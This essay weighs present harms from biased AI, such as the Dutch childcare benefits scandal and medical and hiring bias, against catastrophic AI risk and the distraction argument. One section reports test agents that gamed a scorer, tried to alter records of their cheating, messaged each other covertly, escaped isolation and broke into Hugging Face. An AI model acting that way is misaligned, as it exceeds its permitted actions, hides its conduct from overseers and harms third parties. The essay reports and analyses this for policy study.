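*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The report treats evidence of risk as a matter of degree. It finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, while the case for some future risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A risk shown only in the laboratory falls somewhere between speculative and observed, because a study can show that a system is able to do something dangerous without showing that it will do so in ordinary use.

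Observation is also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues say that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A clean test result may therefore mean only that a system behaved well during the test.

Some researchers and politicians want governments to require strong evidence before acting on AI risks. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill, and he and several members of Congress objected that nobody had observed the dangers it was meant to prevent. The investor Martin Casado wants evidence of marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

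There is a reasonable case for separating speculative risks from observed ones. A law aimed at the wrong danger imposes costs and may be hard to repeal. Restricting a chatbot from giving criminals instructions won't do much good if they can find the same instructions with a search engine.

But the demand for evidence can also work against people who care about present harm. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" and said there was no "massive evidence" of it. Researchers had been publishing such evidence for years. Recorded cases don't end the argument, because an opponent can always ask for more.

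Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but warn that setting the standard too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies control much of the information. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and they come disproportionately from a few countries. Someone who studies fairness in the United States may concentrate on race and gender and miss caste discrimination in India.

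A long record of safety can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to delay action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a reason to be wary of the motives behind such demands, but it doesn't show that any particular claim about AI is true. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 authors on Bommasani's paper had undisclosed ties to companies. They should have disclosed those ties, but an argument for strong evidence can be sound even if its author would profit from delay.

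The best part of their paper is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring every packet to list its ingredients is process regulation. Poor evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, since the label produces information.

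Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of this kind, including registration of the most advanced systems, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. The paper quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault may be used against the firm in court. When Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a requirement to report incidents.

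They probably understate the burden, since 15 sets of paperwork cost more than one. But such rules resemble the measure that costs 1 unit instead of 10, which was worth adopting at every estimate in the tournament table. It makes sense to require less evidence for a cheap, reversible measure than for a ban, just as police need less evidence to open an investigation than a jury needs to convict.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

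Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, they reported that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Events in July 2026 didn't meet the definition, but they provided documented evidence for part of an old argument.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran many copies as agents and meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal system, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research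 infrastructure. OpenAI says no human directed these actions.

The company allowed three outside researchers to investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some joined after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

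The agents' aim was narrow. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their methods. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Even with a detailed record of what happened, people have to infer the agents' motives.

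Nothing suggests the agents wanted to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they tried to alter records of their cheating.

The evidence has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed much of the material with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The model responsible for most of the activity was for internal use only and was running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a public product would do the same.

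The table separates what people have recorded from what they still have to infer.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A hiring program can score women below equally qualified men | Recorded cases |
| AI agents under test can break into another company's systems without instructions to do so | Recorded in July 2026 |
| Public products with normal safeguards would carry out a similar attack | Inference from tests |
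| A future system could escape control permanently | Inference from argument and from incidents that people stopped |
| Such a system would cause human extinction | Inference from argument alone |

### What the intrusion says about extinction

Häggström argues that almost any goal would give a powerful machine reason to gather resources and hide its intentions. The agents collected passwords and access that might help the group, and some looked for ways to cover their tracks, for the sake of a test score. This is much better evidence for that step than a thought experiment about a chess robot. The evidence on self-preservation is different, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. This is consistent with Häggström's argument, since ending a run served the goal, but it is a reason not to assume that every such system will try to stay switched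 on.

OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and began shutting down the tests. It regained control, but by then the agents had been active for more than a week. For an incident like this to end in extinction, a system would have to become far more capable, resist every attempt to stop it, and act in a way that killed everyone.

The less someone expected the incident, the more it should raise their estimate of the risk. Suppose two people agree that AI could cause extinction only if agents become able to attack outside systems without instructions, and that the chance of extinction would then be 5 percent. Before July, one of them thought there was a 20 percent chance that agents would reach this point, which put her overall estimate at 1 percent. The other thought there was a 90 percent chance, which put his at 4.5 percent. After the attack, both estimates should be 5 percent, so hers rises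 fivefold and his rises by half a percentage point. If they also disagreed about the later steps, most of their disagreement might remain.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, adding that it might be the last one we get. That is a personal judgement about the future, which the transcripts could not establish. Fuller inquiries into such incidents could provide better evidence. METR wants them, The Decoder reports, to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

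In the attack, Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, and the agents obtained limited private data. People can now trace damage to the kind of behaviour that AI safety researchers had warned about, so someone who takes the harm-focused approach has a reason to care about that behaviour without believing in an AI takeover.

Some of the failures were also organisational. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. One OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July didn't know about the agents' message board. This supports Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to worry about the people who decide when a system is ready. Compulsory incident reports might catch this sort of failure.

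### How have the forecasts done?

Nordmann had good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a trend. He describes the notes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words through brain signals. Users could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the notes, these devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

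It isn't clear what a similar rate means. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would overtake ordinary speech in about 2013. If it kept rising by 38 bits every four years, users would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020. In 2023, two research teams in California reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early, but the technology was more plausible than Nordmann thought.

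His AI example is also less convincing now. He treated human-level AI by 2050 as an incredible future, but Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems can already answer PhD-level science questions as well as experts. By late 2025, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Lazar recalls that in 2022 many people thought real competence with language would require general intelligence. The shorter expert timelines Häggström described fit this pattern, though they are still forecasts.

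The same systems still fail at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030, a range wide enough to include most forecasts.

Forecasts of what technology will do to society have a worse record, and they have often been too alarming. Lazar lists predictions that the internet would trap everyone in political echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets, and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions. The effects turned out to be smaller or more complicated, partly because people respond to a new technology in ways that nobody can predict from its design.

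These examples aren't a random sample, and Lazar says it is hard to find a futurist who keeps track of past mistakes. But the examples matter to fear of a takeover, because a forecast of extinction depends on both what machines will be able to do and how badly people will respond. Recent experience counts against confidence that machines will remain weak, but it gives much less support to confidence that people will fail to stop them.

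## Do people harmed by biased AI today have a stronger claim?

People who put present harm first usually have particular victims in mind. Some of the best documented are Dutch parents whom the tax office wrongly accused of fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a program to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The program also adjusted its own rules based on past cases. The tax office suspended benefits to the selected families and investigated them, but officials couldn't see which facts had produced a score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

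A parent who forgot one signature could be labelled a fraudster and have to repay a large sum at once. The tax office had to fund its anti-fraud work with the money it seized, which gave it a reason to keep accusing people. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

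The tax office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The data protection regulator fined the office €2.75 million for discriminatory practices. Associated Press (2022) reports a further fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people.

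Amnesty calls the program a small but important part of the scandal. Harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings would have ruined families no matter how the tax office chose whom to investigate, but the program helped determine which families were ruined.

Other welfare systems have raised similar concerns. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, tested a fraud model from Rotterdam with invented profiles. A migrant man's fraud score rose when the reporters added details such as crowded housing, and rose further when they made him young and poor at Dutch. In Denmark, Amnesty examined a model that uses nationality to look for people who have secretly moved abroad. Fortune (2024) reports that 90 percent of the cases opened because of the model turned out not to be fraud. That figure alone isn't evidence of bias, because a search for something rare usually turns up mostly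 innocent people. One would also need to know whether the foreigners the model flagged were innocent more often than the Danes. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Hospitals, résumés and language models

Many American hospitals used a program to decide which patients should get extra care. It had no information about race, but it was biased against black patients. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how sick they were, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that black patients at the cutoff for automatic enrolment had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with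 the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The developer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

Researchers have since tested language models for bias. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a preliminary study in which GPT-4 changed its diagnoses and treatment recommendations with the patient's race or gender. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's social background. The models recommended advanced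 scans more often for patients labelled high-income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six or seven times as often as the medical facts warranted.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while black men scored lower than comparable candidates. The gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Amazon's old recruiting tool had preferred men, so employers can't assume they know which way a new tool will be biased.

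These experiments show what the models recommended, but not how many people those recommendations harmed. A doctor might ignore a bad recommendation, and newer models may behave differently. The experiments are strong evidence of bias, but weaker evidence of harm than the Dutch records. Even a small bias can affect many people. If employers used a model that lowered a million black men's chances of being hired by two percentage points, about 20,000 fewer of them would be hired.

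### Who owes what to whom?

One reason to give the Dutch parents priority is that someone is responsible for what happened to them and owes them redress. The government decided to pay each victim at least €30,000. The responsible minister told parliament that all of the more than 69,000 claims had been assessed by the end of 2025. According to government answers published by the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the average payment was about €40,400 and the total was more than €1.7 billion.

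Identifying the victims was hard. The government paid 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a claim by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them weren't victims. They had qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter. Officials warned from the start that many had received one, and government auditors later confirmed the records. According to NRC's sources, ministers and senior officials ignored the warnings because they were afraid of seeming unfair again. The finance ministry didn't explicitly deny the findings, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to people who weren't victims.

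The scandal therefore only partly supports the idea that victims of present harm can be identified. The tax office knew whose benefits it had stopped, but it is much harder to say which families the program selected because of their nationality.

The government still has a duty to repair the harm. A shop that overcharges a hundred customers and loses the receipts doesn't get to keep the money, nor can it refuse refunds because the money would save more lives if spent on malaria nets. Similarly, the government owes redress to the people its tax office wronged, even if a possible catastrophe would be far larger and future people matter equally.

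But only the wrongdoer owes this debt. A foundation unconnected to the tax office may want to help the parents, but it has no duty to repair what the office did. Responsibility also extends to future harm. A laboratory that builds a dangerous system is responsible for the danger. If the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate, so the laboratory can meet its obligations only before the harm happens.

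### A just transition

Jecker and colleagues, who mostly work in bioethics, argue that society should move towards greater dependence on AI through a just transition. In climate policy, this means, for example, that coal miners shouldn't bear the whole burden of giving up coal. For AI, it means sharing the risks and benefits fairly, with special attention to historically disadvantaged groups. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short companion piece, Jecker and colleagues call for "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and want the communities that AI harms to help find the remedies.

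Some people miss out on AI's benefits because developers have almost no data about them. An average American household can generate a data point every six seconds. In Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people lack internet access, the average household generates none. A medical system trained on American data might work badly for Mozambicans even if nobody meant to exclude them.

The argument is persuasive about how to introduce AI. A rich family that receives a false demand for €5,000 may lose part of its savings, while a poor family may lose its home. When two wrongs are otherwise similar, that is a good reason to first prevent the one that falls on the poor family.

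This argument is less persuasive as a reason to put bias ahead of catastrophe. About a tenth of the world's people live in extreme poverty, and a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too. Jecker and colleagues want people to take this danger seriously alongside present harms and other threats, and point out that it would be inconsistent to halt AI for fear of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons.

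### Do future people count equally?

Another reply comes from longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Toby Ord says neglecting the future favours the few people alive now over the many who could come later. On this view, a woman denied a job in 2026 matters no more than one who will look for work in 2226.

Jecker and colleagues object that most people who speak for longtermism are white men from rich countries and can't claim to speak for all humanity. That is a reason to ask what these longtermists might have missed, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A stronger objection comes from ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that emphasises community. Jecker and colleagues suggest that it permits some partiality towards people alive now, much as a parent may favour a daughter over a stranger.

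They also argue that if AI wipes out humanity, the people who therefore never exist aren't wronged. We can accept that and still give future people equal moral standing. Someone who will be alive in 2226 has as much right as your neighbour not to be poisoned by the waste you bury today, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a right to be born. A longtermist can answer that the loss of all future lives would be terrible even if it wronged nobody. But that argument concerns how much good would be lost, not who has the strongest claim.

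Reducing existential risk may also do less good than longtermists think. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that their calculations often ignore other dangers. For example, if humanity had a one in five chance of dying out every century, surviving this century would give it only about four more centuries on average. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that doubts about the danger from AI may make work on poverty, global health and other present problems relatively more attractive.

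None of this refutes the argument from scale, because extinction would also kill the roughly eight billion people alive today. A person can take their claims seriously without accepting longtermism.

### 1,000 people or 8 billion

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. The bias policy would stop its tax office from falsely accusing 1,000 parents of fraud next month. The office already has their names and will certainly accuse them without the policy. The safety policy would lower the risk of dying in an AI disaster by one in a million for each of the world's 8 billion people, preventing 8,000 expected deaths.

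Adding up the harms favors the safety policy. Even if a false accusation were as bad as a death, the safety policy would prevent eight times as much harm as the alternative. If an accusation were a tenth as bad as a death, the policy would prevent 80 times as much.

Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the hospital program before and after the repair, but nobody could measure whether the safety policy had reduced the risk by one in a million. If the true figure were one in ten million, the policy would prevent only 800 expected deaths. That would still outweigh the 1,000 accusations unless each was at least four-fifths as bad as a death. Being able to check a remedy for bias gives the government more reason to trust its estimated benefit than the safety policy's, but it doesn't give the victims of bias a stronger claim.

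Many philosophers think adding up harms is a mistake. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and you can save him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. With enough viewers, their combined annoyance will outweigh his pain, but no one feels the total. An alternative is to compare individuals' complaints one at a time and act on the strongest. Jones's is much stronger than any viewer's.

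This method compares the complaints each person could make before the government decides. A parent on the list could complain that she is certain to face a false accusation and may lose her home. Anyone else could complain only of a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of dying on a 200-mile drive, which people accept to visit friends. The parent has the stronger complaint, so the method favors the bias policy, and would do so even if hers were the only name on the list.

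*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) gives a similar example in which lives are at stake either way. Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe for a country of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would reduce each citizen's risk by only a tiny amount.

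Some philosophers think complaints can be added together if each is serious enough to compete with the strongest one. Curran tests this view with an example in which Harry sees a child choking across the road and would run a tiny risk of being hit by a car if he crossed to help. Most people think he must cross. Curran concludes that no number of such tiny risks can outweigh a nearly certain death.

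But Harry's duty depends on the size of the risk. In the earlier example of acting now or waiting a year, the measure lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, or one in 200. Harry might reasonably refuse to take a one in 200 risk of death to save a stranger from a false accusation. If so, the risk is serious enough to count, and because 8 billion people face it, the safety policy could be the better choice on this view too.

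### Problems with comparing complaints

The government might have to make such a choice many times. Suppose it made 100,000 of them, each with a new list of 1,000 parents and a new one-in-a-million risk of death for everyone. If it compared people's complaints separately for each choice, it would pick the bias policy every time. That would spare 100 million people, or about one in 80, a false accusation, but it would leave everyone with a nearly 10 percent risk of death that the safety policies could have removed. Almost anyone would prefer a one-in-80 chance of a false accusation to that risk.

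*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that comparing complaints before the event also fails to explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive compensation. Before the Dutch program began, each parent might have faced only a small risk of a false accusation. If that risk was all they could complain about, it is unclear why the tax office owes so much to the parents it ruined. Someone who uses this method to put present victims first may therefore lose one of the best reasons for doing so, which is that those victims are owed repair.

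The tax office's list of names also gives the bias policy an unusual advantage, because a government usually has to regulate a program before anyone knows whom it will hurt. Without the names, the victims' case is weaker, but they still have one. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million claimants will be falsely accused. Each claimant then faces a one-in-10,000 chance of a false accusation, which is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of death if a false accusation is more than a hundredth as bad as dying.

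Steuwer thinks knowing the victims' names shouldn't matter if their fate is already settled. In one of his examples, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but he argues that this person has as strong a complaint as anyone facing certain death. Similarly, a program with fixed rules may be certain to reject a particular woman who has already applied, even if nobody has looked at her file. On his view, she has as strong a complaint as a parent on the list.

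### Would the deaths happen together?

The 8,000 expected deaths could come about in two ways. In the first, AI systems would make separate fatal mistakes in homes and hospitals, so each person's risk would be independent of everyone else's. The number of deaths would then almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. The dead would be statistical victims, people we could be sure existed without knowing who they were.

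Alternatively, a single disaster might kill everyone or no one. The safety policy would then have a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people, and would otherwise save nobody. The average is still 8,000 lives saved, but in neither case would the death toll be 8,000.

Whether the deaths are independent or everyone would die together doesn't affect the expected total or anyone's individual risk. It does matter to people who compare complaints after the event, because they ask how strong the eventual victims' complaints would be and how likely it is that there will be any victims. If the deaths are independent, it is almost certain that about 8,000 people would have a complaint of death, which favors the safety policy. If everyone would die together, Curran argues that we should discount each complaint by the tiny chance that the safety policy makes a difference, which favors the bias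 policy.

| Method | Deaths are independent | Everyone dies or no one does |
|---|---|---|
| Add up expected harms | Safety policy | Safety policy |
| Compare complaints before the event | Bias policy | Bias policy |
| Compare complaints after the event | Safety policy | Bias policy |

Fear of an AI takeover is mostly fear of everyone dying together, so the bottom right cell of the table matters most to this dispute. That result is also the hardest to accept, because the danger counts for less when it threatens everyone at once, even though each person's risk of death is the same in both columns. Most people would say it should count for more, since humanity could recover from 8,000 deaths but not from everyone's.

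Steuwer finds a conflict between two plausible principles behind this result. One is that we should discount a complaint by the chance that the harm won't happen, and the other is that we should treat two dangers alike if they cause the same number of deaths on average. Someone who compares complaints after the event can't follow both when everyone would die together. They have to give up the second, and Steuwer counts this against their method. He prefers to compare complaints before the event, as in the dust cloud example. Someone else could take the conflict as a reason to stop comparing complaints altogether.

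Curran acknowledges that her argument can be turned around this way. The method that puts Arthur's ten patients first would probably also rule out preparing for many natural disasters. She suggests that there may be no consistent theory that both protects people like Jones and lets us guard against catastrophe. So although the comparison shows that multiplying a small risk by 8 billion isn't enough to defeat the claim of the victims of bias, it doesn't show that their claim is always stronger.

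### The duty not to discriminate and the next dollar

Alder can stop using its biased hiring program today. If it keeps using the program, it has to make it fair, and the cost of doing so is part of the cost of hiring people. A firm in this position doesn't face the government's choice between two policies. It couldn't excuse itself by giving the money to AI safety instead, any more than a restaurant could skip cleaning its kitchen and donate the savings to a hospital. The same duty applies to anyone who runs such a system, including a government that also funds research on AI catastrophe.

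Unlike Alder, a foundation deciding what to fund next hasn't wronged the applicants, so it may ask how many people it could help, how badly off they are, how likely the work is to succeed and how much others are already spending. It could reasonably fund safety research while believing that Alder must repair its program.

A foundation might also have reason to help the victims, who often can't make a wrongdoer pay on their own. A modest grant for lawyers or an independent audit might force a tax office to put thousands of cases right at its own expense. Each dollar would then do far more good than a dollar paid directly to the victims. The foundation would have to compare that with what the same dollar could do for safety, and it might not have a good estimate of either.

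## Does fear of future AI take attention from present harms?

The distraction argument concerns cases where fear of future AI determines where money and attention go before anyone has compared safety research with help for the victims of bias. A foundation can instead make that comparison and then choose between the two.

### The best case for the distraction argument

Gebru spoke in June 2023 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Swoboda and colleagues report that she saw talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who dismissed the threat as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She said people were using it to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve.

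The argument is also about who gets to speak. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters by industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". A minister who thinks the main danger is a machine that escapes control will consult people who build such machines, but probably not a parent whom a benefits office falsely accused of fraud.

The strongest version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere. A parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings, and a newspaper has one front page. Extinction makes a dramatic story, while a scoring error in a benefits office is dull and hard to explain. Officials and editors might therefore give extinction more time even if they all believe that bias matters too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one possible reason, which is that people who imagine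 AI as a mind may find speculative dangers more vivid. The paper also says that nobody has yet established how much this contributes.

In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) describe a related pattern, in which heavy ethical attention to speculative future machines lowers the priority of documented harms to people. They blame science fiction, philosophers' attraction to abstract questions, and funders' preference for visible, futuristic projects. But they are criticizing the debate about whether robots could have rights, and someone who worries that machines might suffer may not fear them. They also deny that attention to one subject necessarily displaces attention to the other. Their paper therefore supports the distraction argument only by analogy.

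Calling the risk from future AI a "distraction" assumes that it matters less than present harms. Price (2024) makes this objection to the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a much lower limit, roughly the 1 in 10 million chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. He says the editors can't have had the expertise to show that the risk from AI is that low.

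Price's principle explains why the risk deserves some attention, but not how much. A government could take the risk seriously by spending 1 percent of its AI budget on it or 90 percent, and someone who accepts the principle could still think 90 percent is too much. Whether fear takes anything away from work on present harms is a separate question that needs evidence.

### Four claims about the effects of the fear

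Swoboda and colleagues turn the argument into two premises. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they aren't neutral. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
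- AI companies frame the discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

**Investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its success could have attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the fear added nothing. They add that investors' money could pay for work on present problems. More investment could also make present harms worse by putting more biased products on the market. That would be a good reason to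 object to the hype, but it is a separate objection from distraction.

The heads of the large laboratories signed the statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with no company to protect. Executives in other industries have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing dangers down, as tobacco companies did. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that executives owe their influence to their wealth and position. They accept that calls for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but argue that a wider range of dangers strengthens the case for regulation now. This only partly answers Kak, because a list of signatories that includes many academics still leaves out the people a welfare program has harmed.

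Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer the discussion of AI harms towards the future. In February 2024, Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. A few months later, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from warning officials about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of all harms, not more discussion of distant ones. However, two companies are a small sample, and a company that apologizes for a bad product can still warn of superintelligence at other times.

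Politicians have paid attention to AI's present harms as well as its future risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it focused on the largest models and might miss smaller, specialized ones that were just as dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both its reporting rules for powerful models and its measures against bias.

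Swoboda and colleagues also deny that these effects would amount to distraction, because attention and resources aren't always fixed. But they concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, someone worried about bias might first clean a model's training data, which someone worried about AI takeover could consider useless. A commenter on *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* gives another example. Some people who fear catastrophe have wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, to reduce racing between them, but concentrating power this way could make present harms worse.

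They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". This seems right about the claim that fear of future AI causes all four effects. It is less convincing against the more modest claim that fear has hindered work on bias to some extent, since they offer almost no evidence comparing what happened with what would have happened without the fear.

### A fixed pool or a growing one?

Häggström describes two ways attention to AI safety could affect AI ethics. If the total attention and money for AI's dangers is fixed, any gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But alarm about safety could also persuade people that the whole subject is important, so that the total grows and some of the increase goes to ethics.

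Suppose the pool is 100 units, with 70 for ethics and 30 for safety. If the pool is fixed and safety's share rises to 50, ethics loses 20 units. But if fear helps to double the pool to 200, with 110 for safety and 90 for ethics, people working on bias have 20 more units than before, even though ethics' share has fallen from 70 percent to 45. Whether fear seems to distract from present harms or help address them therefore depends on whether we compare shares or amounts.

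Both comparisons leave out how much ethics would have received without any talk of extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in AI, so the pool might have grown anyway. If it had grown to 160 units and ethics had kept its 70 percent, ethics would have received 112 units. Fear would then have cost it 22 units, even though its budget rose. Funding for work on bias could therefore have risen after 2023 even if the distraction argument is right, and its share could have fallen even if fear helped.

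Some resources are also easier to increase than others. Philanthropists can give more money, and universities can train more researchers over several years, but a legislature can't easily add weeks to its session. Fear of future AI is therefore most likely to distract from present harms where time is short and someone has to set an agenda.

Häggström expected people in AI ethics and AI safety to tell each other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethics. People in safety mostly objected to being told to stop. They may be more polite, but they may also have less reason to complain because they already have the attention, while people in ethics feel that they are losing.

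### What happens when people read about catastrophe?

The largest test of the argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

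In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

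Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

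The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed people's ratings. An adjusted P value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a result that is unlikely to be due to chance. The P values are adjusted because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few unadjusted values are likely to fall below 0.05 by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
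|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
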